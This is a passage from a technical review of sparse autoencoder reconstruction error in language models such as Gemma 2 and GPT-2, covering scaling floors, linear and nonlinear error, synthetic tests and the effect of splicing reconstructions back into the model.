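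The constant is an extrapolation. With 32 active latents, the law predicts that a dictionary of 16 million would still be at about 0.30, and that further widening could remove a third of that. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents, but they ran out of compute before it converged, so it isn't a clean test. The law also holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends broke down at $k = 512$. Many latents were then active on a large share of tokens, and widening the dictionary made much less difference.

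Fitting a floor also takes more data than most public sets of SAEs provide. With only two widths, you can make any floor below the smaller error fit exactly by adjusting $A$ and $\alpha$. Zaher and colleagues studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and most layers shared only two widths. They could fit floors at only a handful of layers, and the values varied between them. At the other layers they had to assume no floor, which underestimates the exponent if there is one.

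The fitted values give some evidence that the floor is not mainly caused by tokens containing more features than $k$ allows. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the floor by only 11 percent, from 0.199 to 0.177, while the shrinking term at 131,072 latents falls by 28 percent. If the floor consisted mostly of known features left out because $k$ was too small, quadrupling $k$ should have lowered it more. Dense noise explains the small drop better, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, 128 directions cover only a little more of the noise than 32 do. But the floors are extrapolated, and errors in the fit could hide a stronger dependence on $k$.

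Gao and colleagues also suggested that some of the error comes from noise. They hypothesized that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured ones to pure noise, and that error in the less structured ones falls more slowly with dictionary width. To measure how error falls on noise alone, they trained autoencoders with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At those rates, a dictionary four times wider removes about 5 percent of the error on noise and 30 percent on the real activations.

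A wider dictionary offers more combinations of $k$ latents, so it should reconstruct any data a little better, even data with no structure to find. On the Gaussian data, that improvement is about 5 percent for a dictionary four times as wide. Most of the improvement on GPT-2 must therefore come from structure in the activations.

The experiment also shows that noise could produce something much like a floor. If noise contributed 0.20 to the FVU at 16,000 latents, it would still contribute 0.17 at a million, and a curve-fitting program could easily treat it as a constant. However, the experiment does not show that GPT-4's activations contain such noise, and Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand the floor. Engels and colleagues found that the part of the error that no linear map can predict stays roughly constant as dictionaries grow, which is a further sign of a component that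 width does not remove.

### Rare features can imitate a floor

A long list of ordinary features can flatten the curve in the same way. Number the features by how much variance each contributes, starting with the largest, and suppose that feature $i$ contributes an amount proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1. Let a dictionary of $n$ latents learn the first $n$ features perfectly and miss all the others. The share of the variance it leaves unexplained is

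$$U(n) = \frac{\sum_{i>n} i^{-a}}{\sum_{i\ge 1} i^{-a}} \approx \frac{n^{-(a-1)}}{(a-1)\,\zeta(a)}$$

where $\zeta(a)$ is the sum in the denominator. The activations contain no noise, every feature is a single direction, and the sparsity limit never gets in the way. The true floor is zero.

With $a = 1.2$, the unexplained share falls as $n^{-0.2}$. Going from 16,000 latents to a million multiplies it by 0.44, taking it from 13 percent to under 6, a drop too large to mistake for a floor. With $a = 1.05$, however, it falls as $n^{-0.05}$, or only 7 percent each time the number of latents quadruples. After the same increase from 16,000 to a million, 81 percent of the original error remains.

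That is almost the same curve as for Gaussian noise, where the error fell by 5 percent with each fourfold increase in dictionary width. A plot of error against width therefore gives little indication of whether the remainder is noise, with no features to list, or consists entirely of features.

The level of the error is more informative than the slope here. If all the variance followed the law with $a = 1.05$, dictionaries would leave 60 percent unexplained at 16,000 latents and 49 percent at a million. The Gemma curve gives 31 and 22 percent, so that law cannot describe all the features in Gemma, though it could describe some of them. If a few common features account for two thirds of the variance and the flat tail accounts for the rest, the tail would leave 20 percent of the total variance unexplained at 16,000 latents, 16 percent at a million, and 11 percent at a billion. The first two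 values are close to the fitted floor of 18.6 percent.

In practice, a tail like this would set a floor on how much is left unexplained. Suppose all features are equally strong and 60 are active on an average token. Under the law with $a = 1.05$, the millionth feature occurs about once in 700,000 tokens, so a training set of 500 million tokens contains roughly 700 examples of it. The billionth occurs about once in a billion tokens, which is too rare to learn from that training set. This fits Olah's picture of a list too long to finish.

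Existing measurements may not be able to rule out a curve with no floor. A pure power law that matches Engels and colleagues' curve at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents has an exponent of −0.084 and eventually goes to zero. Between those two points, the curves are never much more than one percentage point apart, but at a billion latents, 19 percent is unexplained with the floor and 12 percent without it.

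Small differences in L0 could produce a gap of one percentage point. Delisle and Tan found that doubling L0 in GPT-2 cut the content error by 19 percent in one case and 24 percent in another. If Gemma behaves similarly, an SAE with an L0 of 70 would have an FVU at least a point lower than one with an L0 of 60, and the Gemma Scope SAEs were only approximately matched on L0. Gao and colleagues fixed $k$ exactly, so the bend in their curve is better evidence that a single power law is wrong. But a single power law is only the simplest version of the rare-feature explanation. A steep group of common features followed by a flat tail would also produce a bend.

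Undertraining can also bend the curve of error against dictionary size. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ in GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ in GPT-4, where $n$ is the dictionary width. A dictionary 64 times wider therefore needs about 12 to 15 times as much data. If researchers train every width on the same number of tokens, the widest dictionaries will be the least converged, and their error will be higher than it would be with enough training.

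Width is also an imperfect measure of how many latents a dictionary uses. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 dictionaries of 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents for the same number of steps, and the content FVU was 0.176, 0.149 and 0.131. The first doubling removed 15 percent of the error and the second removed 12 percent, but the second added only 69 percent more live latents, since the live counts were about 1,530, 2,864 and 4,852. When error is treated as a power of the live count, the exponents for the two steps are −0.27 and −0.25, so most of the flattening disappears. Three points are too few to establish a law, and some of the latents outside the count may be rare rather than unused, since the paper's default criterion excludes any that fire on fewer than about one token in a thousand. Still, the results show that a curve can flatten because training left some latents unused.

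### What the added latents contain

The error curve is harder to interpret because a new latent doesn't always stand for a new feature. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for volcanoes. A larger one might add a latent for volcanoes, or it might replace the dog latent with separate ones for poodles and terriers. Either change can lower the error. Engels and colleagues report that Bussmann and colleagues (2024) found both kinds of latent in larger SAEs.

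In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested for missing information by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. According to Shi and colleagues, a latent improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction when its direction was unlike any already there, and adding all such latents reduced the squared error by about 10 percent. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed information that the larger one represented.

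A latent whose direction closely matches an existing one has to replace the old latent. If a dictionary already reconstructs poodles with "dog", adding "poodle" as well would count much of the same content twice. But the boundary between new latents and splits is not sharp, because similarity between directions varies continuously, so Leask and colleagues had to choose a threshold.

Their second experiment tested whether latents are atomic, meaning that they cannot be broken down further. They trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, treating those directions as if they were activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and explained 55 percent of the variance of the directions, using about four latents for each. Leask and colleagues interpret the original latents as compositions of more basic concepts, much as a latent for red circles could be made from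 "red" and "circle".

The result is suggestive, but the meta-SAE left 45 percent of the variance unexplained and reconstructed only the dictionary's weights. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment did not test activations or interventions on the model. The simpler parts may therefore be units of the meta-SAE that GPT-2 does not use.

A wider dictionary can reduce the error by learning compositions, without finding any new features. Suppose a token contains 80 features and L0 is fixed at 60. With one latent per feature, the SAE has to leave out 20 features. If the dictionary also has latents for 20 common pairs, those 20 latents can cover 40 features, and the other 40 active latents can cover the rest. The error disappears even though the dictionary represents the same features as before. Part of the shrinking term in Gao and colleagues' scaling law could come from compositions like these.

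Training can favour splitting a feature into more latents even when the data contain nothing further to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025) considered data drawn from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, where a data point's only feature was its cluster. According to Shi and colleagues, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a property with two possible values spread over at least ten latents. Each latent responded to a small set of prompts, and these sets hardly overlapped and had no obvious meaning.

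Widening the dictionary can also make a familiar latent less reliable. Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S. It did not activate on "short", because a separate latent for that word had taken over the information about its first letter. They call this *absorption*, and in their tests on spelling it became more common as dictionaries grew wider and sparser. In the simple case they analysed mathematically, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, so it cannot be detected from the reconstruction error.

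There is also evidence that wider dictionaries find more of what the model represents. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, and checked how well the best single latent could perform each one. Wider dictionaries generally did better. Some improvement is expected because there are more latents to choose from, and they acknowledge that the test assumes a particular view of which features are natural. In models that play board games, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries of 8,192 latents captured the state of the board better than dictionaries of 4,096, although the usual label-free measures could not distinguish them.

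Two dictionaries with practically the same error can thus contain different latents, as Delisle and Tan showed by changing only the training objective. TopK training does not distinguish between one latent that points along PC1 and several that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel. In GPT-2, separate runs learned different combinations, and only 6.4 percent of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions had a close match in another run. Adding a small penalty on the strengths of the latents raised that to 94.9 percent, while the content FVU went from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

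## Predicting the error from the activation

The size of the error doesn't show its cause, so Engels and colleagues tried to predict each token's error from its activation using only linear maps. The idea is that a feature missing from the dictionary is still present in the activation, where a linear map may find it.

### Three regressions

The main data come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Engels and colleagues ran the model on 300 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. After dropping the early positions, they had about 247,000 activations of 3,584 numbers each. They fitted every regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on the other 97,000 by $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. The study also covers Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

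The first regression predicts only the size of the error. It looks for one direction $a$ and a constant $a_0$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(a^\top x + a_0 - \|e(x)\|_2^2\big)^2$$

At layer 20, $R^2$ was between 86 and 95 percent for every combination of width and L0. The full activation was a much better predictor than its length, the number of active latents, the model's loss on the token or the token's identity, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

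The second regression predicts the error vector itself, with a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|Bx + b - e(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The prediction $Bx + b$ is the *linear error*, and the remainder, $e(x) - Bx - b$, is the *nonlinear error*. The $R^2$ of this regression, averaged over the 3,584 coordinates, ranged from 30 to 72 percent at layer 20. It fell as dictionaries became wider and as L0 rose. In the first regression, by contrast, the size of the error became more predictable as L0 rose. Shi and colleagues give wider ranges for all the SAEs in the study, 70 to 95 percent for the size of the error and 15 to 72 percent for the error vector.

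Engels and colleagues also measured how much of the activation remains unexplained when the linear error is added to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx + b\big)$$

At layer 20, the nonlinear error hardly changed with dictionary width. For an L0 of about 60, the fitted line was flat at 0.122. Total FVU falls from 0.31 to 0.22 between 16,384 and a million latents, so the whole improvement must come from the linear error, which falls from about 0.19 to 0.10. The same held for individual tokens, whose linear error shrank with width while their nonlinear error stayed about the same. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error.

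The evidence for a flat line is weaker at other layers. In the two earlier and later layers that the paper's appendix shows for each Gemma model, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries widened. Gemma Scope has few SAEs with matching L0 at those layers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The third regression compares two SAEs of different widths on the same tokens. It fits a multiplier $c$ and a constant so that $c\,\|e_{\text{small}}(x)\|$ plus the constant best predicts $\|e_{\text{large}}(x)\|$. The predictions were good for all pairs of layer 20 SAEs with an L0 near 60, though less so for pairs further apart in width. Larger dictionaries mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Fitting the regression requires both SAEs, but the relationship is so simple that a high $R^2$ lets researchers guess which tokens will remain hard to reconstruct before they train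 the larger SAE.

### Why missing features would make the error predictable

It may seem odd that a linear map can predict a squared length. For a sum of features at right angles to one another, it can. Suppose the features missing from a dictionary include $y_1$, which has strength 3 whenever it is present, and $y_2$, which has strength 1. Take the probe $a = 3y_1 + 1y_2$. If a token contains both features, the error is $3y_1 + 1y_2$, its squared length is $9 + 1 = 10$, and its dot product with $a$ is also 10. If only $y_1$ is present, both numbers are 9. In general, with feature strengths $w_i$ and a probe $a = \sum_i b_i y_i$,

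$$\|e\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad a^\top e = \sum_i b_i w_i$$

If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, so setting $b_i = s_i$ makes the prediction exact. The probe can also work on the whole activation if the features already in the dictionary point in other directions.

Features whose strength varies are less predictable, since a linear function of the strength can't match its square at every value. Engels and colleagues work out the case where strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1. They print a correlation of 0.73, but their formula gives 0.90, or an $R^2$ of 82 percent. For rare features, exponentially distributed strengths would give 75 percent and uniformly distributed strengths would give 94 percent. The measured 86 to 95 percent is therefore compatible with missing features, but only if their strengths don't vary too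 much or the features tend to occur on the same tokens.

Real feature directions are not exactly perpendicular, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the argument still holds using vectors whose components they knew, the reconstructions of an SAE with 131,072 latents. They trained a probe to predict the squared length of each reconstruction. The probe's dot product with a latent's direction was close to that latent's typical strength, as the argument implies.

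The error vector is predictable for a similar reason. If the missing features lie in a part of the space that the learned features hardly use, a linear map can copy that part and ignore the rest. As the dictionary learns more features, the linear error shrinks because less is left to copy. On this basis, Engels and colleagues proposed that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of error that the SAE introduces.

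They then used the scaling curve to estimate the dense component. An SAE with unlimited width would have no absent features, so any remaining linear error would have to be dense. Their fitted floor for the total error is 0.186 and their flat line for the nonlinear error is 0.122, which leaves 0.064, or about 6 percent of the variance. This estimate depends on an extrapolated floor. A power law with no floor fits the same two endpoints and would reach 0.122 at about a billion latents. The total error can't be smaller than its nonlinear part, so beyond the measured widths either the curve would have to level off or the nonlinear error would have to fall.

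### What "nonlinear" describes

The name "nonlinear error" suggests that Gemma stores some information in a nonlinear code. The definition doesn't support that reading. Write $P(\cdot)$ for the best linear prediction of something from the activation. The activation predicts itself perfectly, so $P(x) = x$, and since $e = x - \hat{x}$,

$$e - P(e) = \big(x - \hat{x}\big) - \big(x - P(\hat{x})\big) = P(\hat{x}) - \hat{x}$$

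The nonlinear error is therefore the negative of the part of the *reconstruction* that is not a linear function of the activation. A method that compresses activations linearly has no nonlinear error, however much it leaves out. For example, principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance and discards the others. Its error is 100 percent linearly predictable whether the discarded directions hold features, noise or a nonlinear code.

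An SAE has nonlinear error because its encoder activates some latents and silences others, and the result is not a linear function of the input. The encoder sometimes selects the wrong latents, for example because of interference, but nonlinear error can arise even when it selects the right ones. When a known feature and a missing feature have overlapping directions, reading the known one correctly takes a nonlinear step, which the SAE can perform. The linear map that predicts the error can't reproduce that step, so some of the missing feature ends up in the nonlinear error.

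Shrinkage could cause the opposite confusion, because it is a fault of the SAE that a linear map can predict. If an SAE returned $0.9x$ for every activation $x$, its error would be exactly $0.1x$. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, so they compared the direction of the linear error with that of the activation. If shrinkage explained all of the linear error, the cosine similarity would be near 1, but it was about 0.5. Reconstructions can also be shorter without shrinkage. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction and accounts for 19 percent of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$ times as long as the activation.

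### Comparing the linear and nonlinear parts

If the linear error consists mainly of features and the nonlinear error does not, looking for features in each should give different results. Engels and colleagues chose an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60 because its linear and nonlinear errors were similar in size, then trained a new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent.

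They also compared how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used only the explanation to predict whether the latent would activate on other text. Across 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, the latents for the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher. The advantage held for both strong and weak activations.

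In a third comparison, they predicted the squared length of each part from the activation. The linear error was more predictable than the nonlinear error, as expected if the linear error is closer to a sum of nearly perpendicular features. The squared length of the activation itself was almost perfectly predictable.

These differences all go in the expected direction, but the first two are small. The 54 percent is also only weak support for the idea that the linear error is mostly made of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. The original SAE left 31 percent of the full activation unexplained, so the linear error was much harder to compress sparsely than the activation itself. The features in the linear error may be too rare to learn from 100 million tokens. A commenter on the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests instead that some of them are both weak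 and multidimensional. Such a feature would use up several latents and reduce the error only slightly, so SAE training would tend to leave it out at any realistic width. A linear map doesn't use latents, so it could recover the feature easily.

Engels and colleagues next tried to reduce the nonlinear error. The encoder was the simplest possible cause, so they replaced it with gradient pursuit, an iterative search that keeps the learned directions fixed. At each step, the search adds one latent that matches what is still unexplained, then adjusts the strengths. It stops when it has used as many latents as the original SAE used on that token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, while nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same.

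This rules out the simplest form of their hypothesis. If the nonlinear error came mainly from an encoder that picks the wrong latents or the wrong strengths, a better search should have reduced it. The hypothesis could still hold if the learned directions are slightly wrong, which gradient pursuit can't correct, or if the limit on active latents forces a poor approximation, which would fit the finding that nonlinear error falls as L0 rises. Gradient pursuit is also a greedy search, so it may miss better combinations of the same latents.

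The last attempt used information from elsewhere in the model. The activation after layer 20 is the sum of the activation after layer 19 and the outputs of two components within layer 20, the attention block and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Gemma Scope has SAEs for these as well, and Engels and colleagues used their reconstructions to predict the error of the layer 20 SAE. The predictions accounted for 4 to 14 percent of the variance of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. This could help researchers who trace computations through a model and have to treat the errors as unexplained inputs, but most of each error remains unpredicted.

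The layer 20 SAE's reconstruction predicted 50 percent of its nonlinear error. This number may be misleading, as Engels and colleagues warn, because the nonlinear error is itself computed from that reconstruction (see the identity above).

Some further evidence suggests that the nonlinear error is the part that persists as dictionaries grow. Adding the length of the nonlinear error to the third regression reduced the unexplained variance in larger SAEs' errors by up to 5 percent. Both parts of the error also affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

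### Checks on synthetic data

The split into features, dense component and introduced error can only be verified on data for which the right answer is known. Engels and colleagues built such data from an SAE with 16,384 latents. Its reconstructions are sparse sums of known directions, so they treated each reconstruction as an activation and passed it through the SAE again. They masked some latents to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate a dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the output to simulate introduced error. They then estimated both kinds of noise with the same method they had used on Gemma.

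| Noise added | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| To the input (dense) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| To the output (introduced) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method therefore works on these data, but the two kinds of noise suit it unusually well. Random noise added to the output is independent of the activation, so no linear map could predict it, whereas a real SAE's mistakes depend on the activation, and some, like shrinkage, are linear. The simulated absent features are directions that an SAE had already learned. Whatever makes other features hard to learn may also make them hard for a linear map to separate.

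A second synthetic test failed. Engels and colleagues made activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once and frequencies that followed a power law. They masked some directions to simulate an SAE that had not learned them. They added no noise, so the linear prediction should have recovered everything missing, however many directions they masked. Instead, as they masked more directions, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together fell and then rose, forming a parabola.

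A short calculation accounts for this shape. Let the masked features hold a share $q$ of the variance, and suppose they are spread evenly over the same dimensions as the others. A linear map has no way to tell the two groups apart, so its best prediction of the error is simply $qx$. This explains $q^2$ of the variance of the activations and leaves

$$q - q^2 = q(1 - q)$$

The remainder is zero when nothing or everything is masked, and reaches 25 percent when $q$ is one half. All of it counts as nonlinear error, even though it comes entirely from absent features.

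Engels and colleagues note that earlier work had found that random vectors substitute poorly for language model activations, and they give more weight to the first test. The Gemma results partly support them. With complete overlap, an SAE with an FVU of 0.31 would have a linear share of only 31 percent and a nonlinear FVU of 0.21, compared with about 61 percent and 0.12 in Gemma. Any missing features must therefore lie partly in directions of their own. But partial overlap could still explain some of the nonlinear error, so we can't assume that the flat line at 0.122 measures only the error the SAE introduces.

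### Data without features

Missing features would make the error predictable, but other things might too. Applying the same regressions to data that contain no features can test this. Suppose activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero in 100 dimensions, so that nothing in them is sparse or discrete. Ten directions are strong, with a variance of 10 each, and 90 are weak, with a variance of 0.1 each.

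Now compress these activations as efficiently as possible. Information theory gives the optimal method for Gaussian data, known as reverse water-filling. It sets a level, here 1, and allows each direction an error of that size. Directions whose variance is below the level are not worth encoding, so the compressor drops them. Each strong direction then has an error of variance 1, and each weak direction has an error equal to its whole variance of 0.1:

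$$\text{FVU} = \frac{10 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.1}{10 \times 10 + 90 \times 0.1} = \frac{19}{109} \approx 17\%$$

A linear map from the activation can predict 10 of the 19 units of error, or 53 percent. In the weak directions the error is the activation itself, so the map predicts all 9 units. In the strong directions the best linear prediction of the error is one tenth of the activation, which explains 1 of the remaining 10 units.

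So about half of the error vector can be linearly predictable even when there are no features to find. This requires only that the compressor capture some directions less well than others and that its errors elsewhere correlate with the input. An $R^2$ of this size therefore does not show that the missing part of an activation is made of features.

The same example supports Shi and colleagues' warning that the average $R^2$ over coordinates need not equal the predictable share of the total error. If each coordinate is one of the 100 directions, ten coordinates have an $R^2$ of 0.1 and 90 have an $R^2$ of 1, so the average is 91 percent. If instead every coordinate is an even mixture of all the directions, the average for the same error is 53 percent.

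This Gaussian model does not reproduce the result for the size of the error. An activation $x$ and its opposite $-x$ are equally likely and have errors of the same typical size, but a linear probe's output changes sign from one to the other. The best linear prediction of the squared error is therefore a constant, and $R^2$ is zero instead of 86 to 95 percent.

A small change to the model fixes this. There are 100 strong directions and 900 weak ones. The weak directions have a variance of 0.1, as before, on half of the tokens and 0.3 on the other half, which makes those tokens harder. One more coordinate records the kind of token as 1 or 3, and the compressor copies it exactly. A linear probe can now read a token's difficulty from that coordinate. It predicts 97 percent of the variance in squared error, because the random variation in 1,000 dimensions mostly averages out.

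The table compares the two models with Gemma. In the comparison between compressors, one has a level of 1 and the other 0.5, and their random errors are independent.

| Result | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gaussian | Gaussian with easy and hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.22 to 0.31 at L0 near 60 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Error vector, linearly predictable share | 30 to 72% | 53% | 68% |
| Squared size of error, predicted from the activation | 86 to 95% | 0% | 97% |
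| Size of error, predicted from a weaker compressor's error | high | 2% | 97% |
| Part of the error that better compression reduces most | linear | nonlinear | nonlinear |

The second model also matches the baselines in that the length of the activation predicts the size of the error poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 30 percent, because the strong directions dominate the length and don't reflect difficulty. The size of the linear error is also more predictable than the size of the nonlinear error, but the model exaggerates this difference because its nonlinear error has the same typical size on every token.

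The coordinate for difficulty is arguably a feature, but it is only one feature, it is active on every token, and the compressor reconstructs it perfectly. The error contains no features, and the probe succeeds because the activation carries information about how hard the token is. In a language model, the kind of text could play the same role as difficulty. If an SAE reconstructs computer code less accurately than news reports, and a linear probe can recognise code, the probe can predict much of the error's size without detecting anything in the error. Massive activations are another possible source of this predictability, since Delisle and Tan report that one direction holds about 70 percent of the variance in Gemma 2 9B. However, Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 positions, which removes any massive activations at the start of a passage.

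Both Gaussian models fail on the last row of the table. In the first model, lowering the level from 1 to 0.5 reduces the total error from 19 units to 14. The linear part hardly changes, from 10 to 9.25, while the nonlinear part falls from 9 to 4.75. Gemma's error fell by a similar proportion between 16,384 and a million latents, but its nonlinear part stayed constant and its linear part fell by half. A wider dictionary seems to capture content that smaller ones had ignored, rather than encode the same content more precisely. This would happen if the new latents represented features that were previously missing.

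This trend is better evidence for missing features than any of the high $R^2$ values. It is not conclusive, because an SAE is not an optimal compressor, and a wider one might extend into neglected directions even when they contain no features. The trend is also weaker outside the middle layers. A more direct test would be to train SAEs of several widths on Gaussian data with the same covariance as Gemma's activations and repeat the regressions. If the nonlinear part stayed flat on that data too, the trend would be weak evidence for missing features.

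### SAEs trained on one subject

Another way to test for missing features is to make them easier to learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE trained on general text uses most of its latents for common patterns and has few left for specialised ones. They cite Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. If the linear error consists of such missing features, an SAE trained on a single subject should have less of it.

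They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the dictionaries for the larger model ranged from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs over the whole range of L0. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the use of the enzyme catalase to identify bacteria. The Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison include ones for "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

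O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the first two regressions on both sets of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The medical SAEs' error sizes and error vectors were less predictable, but their nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that medical SAEs capture most of the linear structure and leave an error that is smaller and more purely nonlinear.

The fall in linear error supports the missing-features account. Training on one subject gave the SAE specialised latents, and the part of the error that should contain missing features shrank. But nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, not of the total error, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error itself grew. To take invented numbers, if total FVU fell from 0.30 to 0.22 while the nonlinear part rose from 0.12 to 0.14, the linear part would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.08, and the new nonlinear error would have offset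 a fifth of that reduction.

Neither the account based on missing features nor Engels and colleagues' flat line predicts this increase. Medical SAEs may introduce more error because each trained on only 49 million tokens, or because specialised features overlap more and are harder to tell apart. The increase also counts against O'Neill and colleagues' suggestion that a reasonably sized SAE could learn every feature needed for a subject. Medical exam questions are uniform in format as well as subject, so part of the improvement may come from the text being easier to compress.

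Their comparison comes closest to replicating the original regressions, since it includes Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer of the same model. It does not test whether the results hold for other model families. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still rely on the original measurements for both regressions, and they treat them as evidence of predictable structure in the error, not as an identification of features.

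## What happens to the model when the error is removed

The regressions describe the error but don't show whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers run a model on ordinary text up to one layer, replace each activation $x$ there with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and run the later layers on the replacement. Because $\hat{x} = x - e$, this removes only the error. If the later layers didn't use the error, the output would stay the same. In published tests the predictions get worse, and researchers disagree about how much worse and why.

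### Scoring the damage

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of that probability. KL divergence compares the model's whole list of probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "water" 0.1, and the replacement swaps the last two numbers. If the next token is "tea", the loss on it does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

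Many papers convert the loss into a percentage called *loss recovered*. It places the loss with the SAE on a scale between the loss with the activations set to zero and the loss of the intact model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the layer zeroed. The score is 10/11, or 91 percent, even though the rise from 2 to 3 means that the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by a factor of 2.7. The score is high because the zeroed model is so bad. Researchers usually make the replacement in the *residual stream*, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, and zeroing it deletes everything the model has computed about the text. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 and still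 score 20 percent. Some studies use the average activation as the baseline instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure, the amount of compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the one running on the autoencoder's reconstructions. When they inserted their autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it scored 98.2 percent against the zero baseline, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

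These two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. A model with a loss of 2 would have had a loss of 2.24 if trained with a tenth of the compute. If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 13, a loss of 2.24 corresponds to a score of 98 percent. So almost all of the usual scale covers models too poor for anyone to want, and the improvements that take the most compute fall within the last few percent.

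Calculating the compute figure requires a curve of loss against compute for comparable models, which outside researchers often lack. The 10 percent figure also does not mean that the dictionary contains 10 percent of GPT-4's features, since a few missing features that matter on every token could raise the loss more than thousands of missing rare ones. This dictionary had not finished training, so one of the same size trained to convergence should do better.

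Damage and squared error are closely related within one kind of SAE. When Gao and colleagues kept L0 fixed and changed only the width, both the KL divergence and the increase in loss followed a power law in the squared error. The relation is looser between kinds of SAE. TopK dictionaries did less damage than those with other activation functions at the same squared error, so the direction of the error must matter as well as its length.

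### Random changes of the same size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. Across 2 million tokens, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss about two to four times as much.

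Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The build-up of related errors over many tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstruction was still more than twice as damaging when Gurnee changed only one token in each passage. The gap was much smaller for the outputs of attention blocks, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the result suggested that SAEs leave out exactly the information that the network's predictions depend on.

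A random point is a weak comparison, though, because activations don't vary equally in all directions. In the Gaussian data from the previous section, which have 10 strong directions of variance 10 and 90 weak ones of variance 0.1, a random vector has 10 percent of its squared length in the strong directions. The difference between two activations has 92 percent there, and the error of the best possible compressor has 53 percent. If damage to the output grew in proportion to the squared change in the strong directions alone, the compressor's error would do about five times as much damage as a random vector of the same length. These data contain no features, so a gap like Gurnee's can arise without any missing features.

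A fairer baseline needs perturbations that are distributed like activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already used such perturbations for a different purpose. In toy models of computation in superposition, the network has to suppress the small false readings that interference causes. If GPT-2 did the same, each real activation should lie on a plateau, where small changes hardly affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel found such plateaus. In one test, rotating the activation towards a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no plateau. A real activation also left its plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved towards a Gaussian one.

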